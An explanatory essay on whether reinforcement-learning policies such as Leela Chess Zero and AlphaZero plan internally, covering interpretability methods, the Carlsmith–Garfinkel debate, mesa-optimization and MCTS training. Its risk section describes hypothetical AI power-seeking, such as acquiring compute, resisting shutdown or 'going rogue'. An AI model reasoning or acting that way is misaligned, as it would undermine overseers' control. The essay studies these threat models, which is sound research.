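# Explicit tree search and learned planning in deep reinforcement-learning policies

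## Policies, search and the tools for looking inside networks

Deep reinforcement learning trains neural networks by trial and reward. A neural network takes in numbers that describe a situation, transforms them through successive layers of arithmetic with millions of adjustable weights, and outputs numbers that stand for possible actions. Training adjusts the weights so that actions that led to reward become more probable. Some of the best-known game-playing systems combine the network with a separate, hand-written search program, which tries out possible continuations before each move and uses the network to evaluate them.

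Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine that recreates Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, combines a neural network with explicit search. A user can switch the search off and play whichever move the network rates highest. This weakens the engine, but it still plays well. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) report in *Beyond Search-Imitation* that networks of this kind reach up to human master strength when run once per position. Without the search, which explicitly examines future moves, either the engine no longer plans or the network does some planning that nobody programmed into it. Which of these is true matters outside chess because some arguments that advanced AI could seek power concern systems that plan, and many AI systems have no separate search program.

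### A small game tree

Suppose White has two sensible moves, taking a pawn with the queen or retreating the queen to safety. If the queen takes the pawn, White's chance of winning is 10% if Black traps the queen and 90% if Black misses the trap. If the queen retreats, Black has two ordinary replies, which leave White with a 50% and a 60% chance. The starting position, the two positions after White's move and the four after Black's reply form a game tree.

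An explicit tree search is a program outside the network that works through such a tree. Here it would score the four final positions, assume that Black picks the reply that is worst for White, and so give the capture 10% and the retreat 50%. It would therefore choose the retreat. The search needs a world model, which is a way to work out which position follows from which move. Chess programs can use the rules of the game, while MuZero, a later DeepMind system, learns its own model. The search also needs a value estimate, a prediction of how well the game will turn out from a given position, because a real chess tree is far too deep to follow to checkmate. AlphaZero and Leela get that estimate from a network and grow the tree by Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which runs more simulations on moves that look promising.

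A policy network takes the position and, without searching a tree, outputs a probability for each available move, say 70% for the capture and 30% for the retreat. A forward pass is one run of an input through the layers to an output, and for a network like Leela's it takes the same amount of computation whether the position is easy or hard. The raw policy is the policy network playing alone, with one forward pass per move. With the probabilities above, it captures the pawn and may lose its queen.

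*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes Leela's networks as having both a policy output and a value output. A program can therefore also try every legal move, run the network on each resulting position and keep the move with the best value. This takes about 20 forward passes instead of one. Monroe and colleagues still class it as play without search, although the program uses the rules to look one move ahead. In the queen example, its success would depend on whether the value estimate after the capture already reflects a trap that Black has yet to spring.

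Researchers also sort agents by whether they have a world model, which is a separate, explicit model of how the environment changes. A model-based agent has one that it can use when acting or training, while a model-free agent learns from reward without one. Leela's raw policy doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it uses no such model when it moves but was trained on games from a search that used the rules of chess throughout.

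### Planning in training and planning at the board

Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of planning by when they happen. In decision-time planning, the agent uses its model to choose its next action. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes background planning as the agent using its model to improve itself while it is not interacting with the real environment. Alver and Precup found that classical background planning outperformed classical decision-time planning, but that modern decision-time planners could match or outperform background planning.

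During Leela's training, search picks the moves in practice games, and the policy network learns to reproduce how the search divided its visits among the available moves. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes this procedure in detail. Researchers therefore agree that planning went into the raw policy but disagree about what happens during the forward pass, partly because "planning" has several meanings in reinforcement learning.

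Suppose the network trains on the earlier queen position, with the search result as its target, until the policy gives the retreat 90%. It now produces in one pass an answer that previously required the whole search tree. Training a network to reproduce the output of a slower or stronger procedure is called distillation. The resulting saving is called amortization, because planning happens once, during training, and later decisions reuse the result with a small, fixed amount of computation.

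Training a network to predict the results of search can require a lot of computation up front. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish, a leading search-based chess engine, to score 15.3 billion pairs of positions and moves at 50 milliseconds each. This would take a single machine running nonstop roughly 8,864 days, or 24 years. They then trained networks of up to 270 million weights to predict the scores.

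It is much harder to establish what a network retains from such training than what resources the training used. The network could hold something like a lookup table that stores this exact position with the word "retreat". It could hold rules of thumb, such as a penalty for placing the queen among enemy pieces with few escape squares. Or it could have learned a procedure that works out Black's trapping reply afresh and lowers the capture's rating accordingly. All three produce the same move here, but they differ in unfamiliar positions, where the table has no entry and the rule may misfire because the queen has a hidden escape.

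Ruoss and colleagues have good evidence that their networks don't just look up memorised positions. Only 1.33% of the starting positions in their puzzle test also appeared in the training data, and their largest network solved about 95% of the puzzles. They conclude that a network can learn an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based evaluation. This goes a little beyond their result, because a network with enough good rules would also cope with new positions. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) faced the same ambiguity in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, which studied an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The agent's behaviour looked like planning but could have come from "complex learned heuristics".

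Harder tests of play do not show whether a network calculates ahead either. Miłosz and colleagues gave a released Leela network positions with a forced checkmate and found that its accuracy fell from 99.9% for mates in one to 58% for mates in five. A network that can calculate only a limited number of moves ahead could decline this way, but a set of rules that fits short, common mating patterns better than long ones would decline in much the same way. Small error rates also compound, because a mate in five counts as solved only if the network finds five good moves in succession, each in a separate forward pass.

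### What a rating measures

Claims about strength without search usually come as Elo ratings, after the physicist Arpad Elo, who devised the system for human chess players. Differences between ratings predict results. If a win counts 1 and a draw one half, a player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score per game of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A raw policy can be very strong by human standards and still lose almost every game to the same network with search. In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, Leela had an Elo rating of 2858 with 400 search simulations per move and 2292 with its policy network alone. Under the Elo formula, equal players each expect to score 0.5 per game, and a player with a 200-point lead expects 0.76. Leela's lead with search was 566 points, which gives an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−566/400)), or about 0.96. Over 100 games, the searching version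 should score about 96 points and the raw policy about 4. AlphaZero was rated 2470 with search and 1777 without, for an expected score of 98 points to 2.

Rating differences predict results only within one pool of players, and adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating would change no prediction. On the chess site Lichess, the largest network of Ruoss and colleagues had a rating of 2299 against bots and 2895 against humans. This difference is larger than the gap between Leela with search and Leela without it. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that humans resign lost games where bots play on, that the two populations rarely meet, and that bots may punish tactical slips more severely. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists the 2895 beside ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, but those two ratings come from a separate list for computer engines, so they can't be meaningfully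 compared with the 2895. Monroe and colleagues report 2374 for the raw policy of a newer Leela network, which is comparable with 2299 because they entered both networks in one tournament and fixed the scale using the older network's rating.

Claims in paper titles also warrant suspicion. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a Leela network playing without search, and its evidence for the network's strength includes a 5–0 result against a human rated above 2100. Under the Elo rating formula, a 2400 player is expected to score 85% against a 2100 player, so five wins barely distinguish a master from a grandmaster. Miłosz and colleagues, who worked with the same network, avoid the word "grandmaster" and note that nobody has tested these networks at classical time controls.

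### Reading and editing activations

Several mechanisms could produce strong play, so researchers examine the network's activations, the intermediate numbers that its layers produce on a given input. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced one tool for this, the linear probe, which is a simple model trained to read one piece of information from the activations. For the queen example, a researcher would record activations on thousands of positions, label each position by whether Black can trap the queen, and fit a weighted sum of the activations that separates the two groups. If the probe also works on positions outside its training set, the information is present in the activations in an easily readable form. However, the probe may have computed the answer itself. Bush and colleagues guard against this by training a second probe on the raw board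 and comparing the two. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes another safeguard, which is to train the probe on random labels as well and subtract that score from its score on the real labels.

A probe can show that information is present in a network, but not whether the network uses it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that adds three numbers and is small enough to check by hand. One internal unit holds the sum of the first two numbers, another holds the sum of all three, and the last holds the third number alone. The output copies the unit with the full sum and does not depend on the other two. For the input 2, 3, 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe can read the partial sum, 5, without error, but the network does not add in two stages, because nothing later uses that 5. Similarly, a probe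 could detect Black's trap in a chess network even if no later layer uses that information.

Failed probes are also hard to interpret. *Representation in large language models* (2025) treats the failure of every attempted probe as strong, though not conclusive, evidence that the network lacks the information and relies on something like a lookup table. Barez and colleagues are more cautious, because a probe may be too simple to detect the information in the form the network stores it. Their caution seems safer when only one or two kinds of probe have failed.

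Ablation directly tests whether a network uses a component. The researcher sets the component's activations to zero and watches the output. In the adding network, zeroing the partial sum leaves the answer at 9, while zeroing the full sum changes it to 0. If the output gets worse, the behaviour depends on the component, at least on the inputs tested. The test does not show which piece of information mattered, because a component in a large network may carry many. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, add that zero is an arbitrary value that can give later layers inputs unlike those they normally receive, and that replacing the activations with their average is slightly better. A network may also use a component whose removal does no damage, because other components sometimes take over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup made up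 about 70% of the lost effect.

Activation patching is more selective. It replaces part of a network's activations with those from another input. In the adding network, the input 1, 1, 1 gives a full sum of 3. Copying that 3 into the run on 2, 3, 4 changes the output from 9 to 3, but copying the partial sum leaves it at 9. In the queen example, the researcher would run the network on the original position and on a near-copy in which one displaced pawn spoils the trap. They would then copy one component's activations from the near-copy into the original run and check whether probability moves from the retreat to the capture. Because the positions differ by only one pawn, a shift would be evidence that the component helps process that difference.

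The direction of the transfer affects what a positive result means. Copying activations from the altered position into the original, as here, tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour, while copying from the original into the altered position tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. If two components each carry a signal of the trap and either signal is enough, corrupting one component changes nothing, so the necessity test misses both, but restoring either one brings the retreat back. If the network needs both signals, corrupting either component stops the retreat, but restoring only one does not bring it back. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different ways of corrupting the input and measuring the effect could also lead to different interpretations.

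Researchers can also combine probing with editing. Barez and colleagues describe amnesic probing, in which researchers remove from the activations only the direction that the probe reads and then check the network's behaviour, and a form of patching that transfers only that direction between inputs. Bush and colleagues similarly probed their Sokoban agent for its future moves, then altered what they found to see whether the agent acted differently. If such an edit made the chess network take the pawn, that would be good evidence that information about the trap helps to produce the retreat, but it would not show whether the network had compared the retreat with other moves or followed a single line of play.

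## What counts as planning: the Carlsmith and Garfinkel dispute

Some researchers would accept a successful edit of that kind as evidence that the chess network planned, while others would also want evidence that it had compared the retreat with the capture. The answer depends largely on how planning is defined. Joe Carlsmith and Ben Garfinkel had a similar disagreement in a public exchange in 2021 about AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, with its tree search switched off. They roughly agreed about what such a network was likely to be doing, but not about what would make it a planner.

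### Carlsmith's definition

Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, needed a definition of planning for an argument about catastrophic risk. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which bring significant power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. These systems would also have "strategic awareness", meaning that their models of the world represent reasonably accurately what would follow from gaining power over people. Finally, they would engage in agentic planning, using models of the world to make plans that serve their objectives and then carrying those plans out.

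More precisely, an agentic planner uses a model of how its actions lead to outcomes and selects actions whose outcomes rate highly by some criteria. In the queen example, the model would link the capture to Black's trapping reply, and the criterion would be White's chance of winning. Carlsmith's standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. Pulling a hand away from a hot stove is more like a reflex than like planning.

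Carlsmith does not require a particular algorithm. A system counts as planning if what it does is close enough to this description to justify predicting its behaviour in the same way. Its objective need not exist as an explicit function, it need not learn after training, and it may plan in some circumstances but not in others. It may also plan to take a single action, which matters for game-playing networks that output one move at a time. Carlsmith doubts there is a sharp line between planning and rules of thumb, because all complex thought consists of many simple steps.

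By this standard, AlphaGo, AlphaZero, MuZero and some self-driving cars are agentic planners, while thermostats and bottle caps are not. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the strategy game StarCraft, carries out complex, flexible strategies over long periods, but Carlsmith could not tell whether it does something close enough to representing the long-term consequences of its actions and acting on those representations. A system that writes a business plan on request does not qualify unless it selects its output to promote its own objectives.

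All three game-playing planners on this list use explicit tree search, so the list does not show whether a raw policy can plan. The treatment of AlphaStar also fits awkwardly with a standard based only on prediction, because AlphaStar's long-term strategies would then be strong evidence of planning. Carlsmith wants to know what happens inside the system as well.

One way to reconcile the two is to require that the predictions hold in unfamiliar situations. In familiar positions, an observer who assumes planning can predict a lookup table's moves as well as a calculating network's. If the queen gains a hidden escape, the observer would predict that White will now take the pawn, which the calculating network might do but the table could not. A network can therefore meet Carlsmith's standard over a narrow range of situations and fail it over a wider one, and his definition sets no minimum range.

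### AlphaGo without its tree search

*Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2021) collected responses to the report from a dozen reviewers. One of them, the AI governance researcher Garfinkel, asked for more clarity about the role of planning and discussed it further with Carlsmith in the comments. Garfinkel's answers implied a 0.4% chance of the catastrophe the report describes, compared with Carlsmith's estimate of about 5% at the time.

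Carlsmith replied to the review that a feedforward network, which passes information through its layers once without looping back, could presumably do whatever people do when they plan a trip. Garfinkel answered that AlphaGo with MCTS simulates the implications of different plays and uses the simulations to make better decisions, but he saw no sense in which the network does this without MCTS. He thought the network might play as well as a person given enough good training, but that the underlying cognition would still be different.

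Garfinkel then proposed testing whether a system can improve its decision without further learning, as a planner can. A chess player who sees an obvious move can imagine continuations and may find a better one. AlphaGo with search can also improve its move if an operator lets it run more simulations. The raw policy cannot use extra time this way, because training has fixed the move probabilities it outputs for a given board.

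Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the reviewers, thought that a large enough network might run simulations internally. He agreed that AlphaGo's network probably did nothing very detailed like this, but he expected that a network with more size and training eventually would, because the simplest circuit that scored highly in training would be one that simulates moves. Garfinkel said he would probably disagree, though he accepted that, on a looser conception of planning, a single forward pass might do something roughly equivalent to MCTS. He mainly doubted that a forward pass was deep enough, since planning tends to take many sequential steps and a forward pass has only as many as the network has layers. He put AlphaGo's network at eight layers, which seemed to him far too few for meaningful planning.

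A commenter who was apparently Kokotajlo agreed that eight layers seemed too few. People think about a move for seconds or minutes, at roughly 100 sequential steps per second, so even ten seconds would allow about 1,000 steps. Another commenter expected shallower networks to achieve more, because a search gets much of its benefit from the first few positions it examines and because a designer can run the same layers repeatedly. This commenter also cited evidence from a researcher named Jones that extra training can replace search at a favourable rate. That evidence concerns playing strength, and a network could match a searching program's strength without simulating anything.

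The depth argument is sound for long calculations but weaker for short ones. The number of layers limits how many steps a network can perform in sequence, but a single layer can process many lines of play in parallel. Searching the small queen tree takes only a few sequential steps: representing the two moves, finding Black's best reply to each, and comparing the results.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studies a network with three layers that run three times per action, for a total of nine layers of sequential computation. That is almost exactly the depth Garfinkel thought inadequate, but the network still forms an internal plan, meaning future actions that researchers can read from its activations and change by editing those activations. Being recurrent gives it an advantage over AlphaGo's network, because it carries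 its activations over from one action to the next and can continue an unfinished calculation.

### Two kinds of planning and three tests

Carlsmith replied that he and Garfinkel had different things in mind. In what he called "Joe-planning", something like simulation happens inside the system, and the output depends on it in the right way. In "Ben-planning", something like simulation happens and the agent's overall policy is different and better afterwards. To tell them apart, he suggested giving an agent the same input twice. If the simulations it ran the first time can improve its performance the second time, it is Ben-planning. People usually do both, since planning about a problem yesterday can help them do better on it today. Carlsmith claimed only that feedforward networks could do Joe-planning in principle, and he agreed that it would be hard for shallow ones to do much of it.

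Carlsmith devised the repeated-input test to capture Garfinkel's view, but it differs from the test Garfinkel had proposed. Garfinkel's test checks whether extra time improves a single decision, while Carlsmith's checks whether anything kept from that decision improves a later run on the same input. If AlphaGo with MCTS discards its tree after each move, more simulations still improve the move, but a second run on the same board starts from nothing and does no better than the first. It therefore passes Garfinkel's test and fails Carlsmith's. The table below adds some invented cases.

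| System | Simulates possible futures to choose a move | Chooses better with more time on one move | Does better when the same input comes again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person playing chess | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaGo with MCTS, discarding its tree after each move | Yes | Yes | No |
| Program that always searches exactly two moves deep | Yes | No | No |
| Program that runs exactly 400 simulations per request and saves its tree | Yes | No | Yes |
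| Go network that averages its output over more and more rotated and mirrored boards | No | Yes, slightly | No |

The two-move searcher fails Garfinkel's test because nobody can give it more time, but it still plans in Carlsmith's sense because it simulates futures. The averaging network passes the test without ever representing a future move, since it improves with more computation only because its errors partly cancel. Improvement with time is therefore some evidence of planning, and much better evidence when researchers can also see what the system does with the time.

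Garfinkel did not think the answer for feedforward networks mattered much in practice, because he expected other kinds of network to be more important. He used the example to distinguish conceptions of planning, and suspected that differences over planning were an underappreciated source of disagreement about AI risk.

### Definitions that look inside the system

Carlsmith's phrase "something like simulations" leaves open what a researcher should look for in a network. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) uses "planner" even more loosely. It separates the world model from the planner, which uses the model's predictions to choose actions that optimize an objective. The planner may be a search procedure, a value function or simply a policy. This separation is useful for describing the parts of a system, but it lets a policy network count as a planner regardless of how it chooses actions.

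Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) give a much stricter definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective that the system explicitly represents. The definition depends on the algorithm the system runs, not on how it behaves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the person who designed it did all the optimizing. Training is an optimizer, since it searches for weights that score well. If it produces a network that is also an optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues call that network a mesa-optimizer.

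Carlsmith wrote partly in response to this definition and dropped its requirement of an explicit objective. In chess, for example, a network might follow the capture to the loss of the queen and then lower the capture's probability, without any single component that scores positions by the chance of winning. Carlsmith could count this as planning, but Hubinger and colleagues would not count it as optimization. They assume that search gives a system enough structure to have coherent objectives, but say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

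Hubinger and colleagues also offer an argument about when training should produce a searching network. They imagine an environment with N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training can supply P bits of optimization, where one bit halves the set of options still in play. Producing a network that can supply x bits of its own in each situation costs f(x) bits. Training has to spread what is left over all N situations, while the network can direct its whole effort at the one it faces. The total for each situation is

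(P − f(x))/N + x,

and training should favour the x that makes this largest. Suppose for illustration that P is 1,000 and f(x) is x². With 4 kinds of situation the best x is 2, and each situation gets 249 bits from training and 2 from the network's own search. With 40 kinds the best x is 20, and each gets 15 bits from training and 20 from search. The more varied the environment, the more it pays to work things out on the spot.

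The model's assumption of completely different policies fails in chess, because chess positions share many patterns and a rule learned in one helps in countless others. Hubinger and colleagues themselves call it a toy model with questionable assumptions. Chess has far more than 40 positions, so the model would otherwise seem to predict that strong chess networks will search. Hubinger and colleagues did suggest that a simple model-free agent that learned to play chess well would plausibly have to perform something like a tree search internally.

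Some of their other considerations count against internal search in AlphaZero and Leela. A limit on running time favours rules computed in advance, and a single forward pass is strictly limited. The hand-written search around the network also reduces the benefit of learning another one inside it. The Sokoban network, however, has a memory that lasts from step to step, which favours internal search.

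Bush and colleagues needed conditions they could check in an agent without an explicit world model. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts in ways that those plans influence. A plan is a sequence of possible future actions, and the agent can use any method to predict consequences. They argue that this definition is very close to those in classical AI, where planning means searching for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and neuroscience, where it means selecting actions by how desirable their outcomes are.

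Evaluation is the hardest of these conditions to check. Probes can find a plan and edits can show its influence, but a researcher has to infer evaluation from how the plan changes. Bush and colleagues accept signs such as an agent avoiding or improving bad plans as evidence of evaluation. An agent could show these signs while considering only one plan at a time, by drafting a route, detecting a fault and repairing it.

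Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish more sharply between having a plan and searching for one. They call a plan causally represented if it meets two conditions. First, a simple model, such as a linear probe, can predict the agent's future actions from its current activations. Second, editing those activations changes the agent's later actions in line with the probe's new predictions. They define search as generating multiple complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest value.

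An agent can have an internal plan that causes its behaviour without evaluating anything. For example, a delivery robot might store a memorised route as a list of turns. The list predicts where the robot will go, and editing it changes where the robot goes, but if someone blocks a street, the robot will still drive up to the barrier. Neither Bush and colleagues nor Carlsmith would count this as planning, because the robot does not use a model of outcomes to choose its turns. Evidence of an internal plan is therefore only part of the evidence that their definitions require. This distinction has already led to different conclusions about very similar Sokoban agents. Bush and colleagues describe theirs as performing a kind of search, while Taufeeque and colleagues conclude, with low confidence, that theirs does not.

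### Why the definition matters for arguments about risk

Carlsmith's argument relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that power is useful for so many goals that systems with quite different goals would have a reason to seek it. Power here includes money, computing resources and freedom from being switched off. Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim about capable systems with strategic awareness that plan in pursuit of flawed objectives. On this account, AlphaGo plans but is no threat because it models only the game of Go.

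One of his examples is a system that runs an electricity grid and, because its objectives are flawed, supplies only one of two towns during certain storms. This is harmful, but the system is not seeking power. Now suppose that more computing capacity would help it keep that town supplied, and that it had no access to extra capacity during training. A system that predicts the results of unfamiliar actions and chooses by those results could acquire the capacity the first time an opportunity arose. A system that runs on learned rules would do so only if one of its rules happened to extend to the new case. In his exchange with Garfinkel, Carlsmith cared most about Joe-planning because a system that does it could work out that power would help, without having to learn anything new from the experience.

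Agents that follow rules of thumb can also seek power. OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek, rewarding the hiders only for staying out of sight. The hiders learned to take control of ramps by locking them in place before the seekers could use them. Carlsmith says it is unclear how much planning to attribute to these agents, and they may have needed none, since training repeatedly rewarded whatever kept the seekers out.

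He also sketches a version of instrumental convergence that does not mention planning. If a system reliably brings about some outcome in many complex circumstances, and seeking power would bring it about in a new circumstance, then we should expect the system to seek power there, provided that its behaviour generalises that far. The argument depends almost entirely on that last condition. It is also weakened because developers can penalise the power-seeking they observe in training. A planner is harder to make safe this way, because it would have to keep rejecting useful plans that its own model of the world lets it find.

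A separate worry is that if a system has a setting for search depth or number of simulations, somebody can give it more time and so make it more capable without retraining it, and perhaps without repeating the safety tests. Carlsmith agreed that such a setting would be more worrying, but thought it largely independent of his distinction between two kinds of planning. A raw policy lacks this setting, but that is limited reassurance, because anyone with the network and a model of the environment can build a search around it. Leela gains 566 rating points when search is added to its network. Carlsmith also thought Ben-planning more dangerous in one respect, since an agent that changes its own policy without new data is more likely to behave unexpectedly.

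In a later essay in the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith sets out what else must be true for an AI system to "go rogue", meaning that it seeks power in problematic ways that nobody intended. He describes agentic planning as the ability to search over plans, choose between them by some criteria and execute them. This definition is closer to Hubinger and colleagues' than his earlier one was, because it mentions search, but it still does not require an explicit objective function.

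Besides being able to plan, the system must use planning to produce the behaviour in question. A language model, for example, may be able to write a decent business plan without choosing its words by predicting their effects. The system must also stick to its plan long enough to carry it out, and the plans it considers must include one for seeking power.

The essay adds conditions on what the system wants. The system must care at least a little about causing some outcome in the world, over a period long enough to gain power and then use it. Going rogue must also look better to the system, all things considered, than its best alternative. Carlsmith compares this to an employee who is considering stealing $10 million from her company and thinks she has an even chance of success. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money, how content she is with her job, how much she minds lying and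 stealing, and how much she fears being caught. Evidence that a chess or Sokoban network plans is relevant to the first of these conditions and perhaps the second, but has almost no bearing on the others.

### Five tests for the cases that follow

The definitions above give five questions to ask about a trained network. A network can pass some of these tests and fail others.

1. Does it choose better when it gets more time or computation on an unchanged situation, with no further training? This is Garfinkel's test. A pass is weak evidence unless researchers also know what the network does with the time, because simple averaging can pass as well.

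2. Does it have an internal plan? Researchers must be able to read future actions from its activations, and editing them must change its behaviour to match. This is what Taufeeque and colleagues mean by a causally represented plan, and the robot with the memorised route would pass.

3. Does it evaluate its plans? It should keep, repair or abandon a plan because of the consequences that it predicts. Bush and colleagues require this in addition to an internal plan, and one plan at a time is enough.

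4. Does it perform an internal search, by generating several candidate plans, evaluating them and selecting among them? Hubinger and colleagues also require that the network explicitly represent the objective that it uses to score the candidates.

5. Does the assumption that it chooses actions for their outcomes correctly predict what it does in unfamiliar situations, especially where habits from training would lead to a different action? This is Carlsmith's standard, applied to the situations that matter most for instrumental convergence.

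## AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero: training a network to imitate its own search

The original AlphaGo, which Carlsmith and Garfinkel used as their example, had a policy network that DeepMind trained to predict the moves of human experts and then improved by reinforcement learning. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) reports that this network, without any search, won 85% of its games against Pachi, which used MCTS and was one of the strongest open-source Go programs of the time. AlphaGo Zero, which according to Google DeepMind (2017) "becomes its own teacher", uses no human games. Instead, a tree search chooses every move in games that the program plays against itself, and the network learns to imitate the search. AlphaZero applies almost the same procedure to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Because every training target for its policy comes from a planner, AlphaZero is a natural place to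 look for planning inside a network.

### One simulation of the search

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a search that starts from the current position, called the root, and normally adds one position to its tree with each simulation. For each move a from a position s in the tree, the program stores a visit count N(s,a), the number of simulations that have gone through the move; an average value Q(s,a), the mean of the values from those simulations; and a prior P(s,a), the probability that the policy network gave the move. Values run from −1, a certain loss for the player making the move, to +1, a certain win.

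A simulation begins with selection. From the root, the program follows the move with the highest score

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a)),

where Σ_b N(s,b) adds up the visits to all the moves available in s, and c is the exploration constant, a number that the designer picks. The first term favours moves that have done well so far. The second is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly and the search has seldom tried, and it shrinks as a move collects visits. The program applies the same rule at the next position, where the other player chooses, and continues until it reaches a position that is new to the tree.

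Expansion adds the new position to the tree, with a branch for each legal move and all visit counts at zero. To evaluate the position, the program runs the network once to get the priors for the new branches and a value estimate v. If the game is already over, the program uses the actual result instead. Backup then passes the value up the path to the root, reversing its sign at each move because a good position for one player is bad for the other. It also adds one visit to each move on the path and updates that move's average to include the new value.

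Suppose the capture in the queen example has three visits and an average value of 0.4. A fourth simulation selects the capture and then Black's trapping reply, which is new to the tree. Ignoring draws, White's 10% chance of winning after the trap corresponds to −0.8 on this scale. If the network estimates this correctly, the capture's average drops to (3 × 0.4 − 0.8)/4 = 0.1, and later simulations become more likely to try the retreat.

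When the simulations run out, the program converts the visits at the root into search probabilities,

π(a) = N(s,a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b N(s,b)^(1/τ).

With the temperature τ at 1, a move's probability is its share of the visits. Lower temperatures concentrate the probability on the most visited move. Visit counts are more reliable than average values, because one overestimate can give a move a high average, but the move gets a large share of the visits only if its value stays high in later simulations.

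### The training loop

Training starts from random weights. The program plays both sides of a game, running a search of 1,600 simulations before each move and drawing the move from the search probabilities π. After the first 30 moves, it plays the most visited move instead. To help the search find moves the network underrates, the program mixes random noise into the priors at the root, with a weight of 25%. For every position s in the finished game, it saves s, π, and the result z, which is +1 if the player to move won and −1 if that player lost.

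The network then trains on positions from many recent games. Given s, it outputs move probabilities p and a value estimate v, and training adjusts its weights θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ_a π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖².

The first term pushes the value estimate toward the result of the game. If four similar positions led to three wins and one loss, the estimate with the smallest error is their average, 0.5. The second term, the cross-entropy, is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the search's. The third adds up the squares of all the weights and multiplies the sum by a small constant k, here 0.0001, to discourage overfitting. The updated network then guides the next round of searches. Silver and colleagues repeated this cycle for 40 days and 29 million games in the longer of two training runs.

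Unlike the policy, the value estimate v learns from the results of games in which the search chose the moves, so it comes to predict how well the searching program would do from a position. The raw policy might do much worse from the same position.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which keeps this loss but lets z be 0 for a draw. AlphaZero updates a single network continually, whereas AlphaGo Zero used a new network for self-play only if it beat the previous best by a clear margin. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second, against 70 million for Stockfish, and still won their match without losing a game. Because its search examines so few positions, it depends heavily on the network to direct it to the right ones.

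### A worked example with two moves

Take a position with two moves. The network gives move A a prior of 0.8 and move B a prior of 0.2, but B is better: whenever the search tries A it finds a value of 0, and whenever it tries B it finds 0.5. The exploration constant is 1. After n simulations, of which N_A went to A and N_B to B, the scores are

A: 0 + 0.8√n / (1 + N_A)

B: 0.5 + 0.2√n / (1 + N_B).

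The table shows these scores at several points in the search. At the start both bonuses would be zero, so the first row uses max(n, 1) in place of n, a convention from *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026).

| Simulations so far | Visits to A | Visits to B | Score of A | Score of B | Next simulation tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.800 | 0.700 | A |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.700 | B |
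| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.566 | 0.641 | B |
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 0.506 | 0.590 | B |
| 97 | 14 | 83 | 0.525 | 0.523 | A |
| 100 | 15 | 85 | 0.500 | 0.523 | B |

The search starts with A, the move to which the network gives the higher probability, but finds nothing good there and spends most of its simulations on B. It still returns to A occasionally, because A's bonus grows while the search visits B. After 100 simulations, A has 15 visits and B has 85, so with a temperature of 1 the policy target is 0.15 for A and 0.85 for B.

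With natural logarithms, the cross-entropy between this target and the network's current output is

−0.15 log 0.8 − 0.85 log 0.2 = 0.03 + 1.37 = 1.40.

The cross-entropy would fall to its minimum, 0.42, if the network also output 0.15 and 0.85. A policy network computes its probabilities from one raw score per move, and the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to each raw score is p(a) − π(a). This is 0.8 − 0.15 = 0.65 for A and 0.2 − 0.85 = −0.65 for B. Training moves against the slope, so it lowers A's raw score and raises B's. If training could change the raw scores directly, with a step size of 1, one step would move the probabilities from 80/20 to about 52/48, and a second step to about 34/66. A real network shares its weights among all positions, so each step is much smaller and also changes the output in other positions.

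Suppose the network's priors eventually reach 15/85 and the program searches the same position again. With the new priors and the same 100 simulations, the visits split 2 to 98. A single search from the original priors would have needed about 6,300 simulations to give B 98% of the visits. Repeating the loop can therefore give the network a stronger preference than any one of its training searches could have produced from the original priors.

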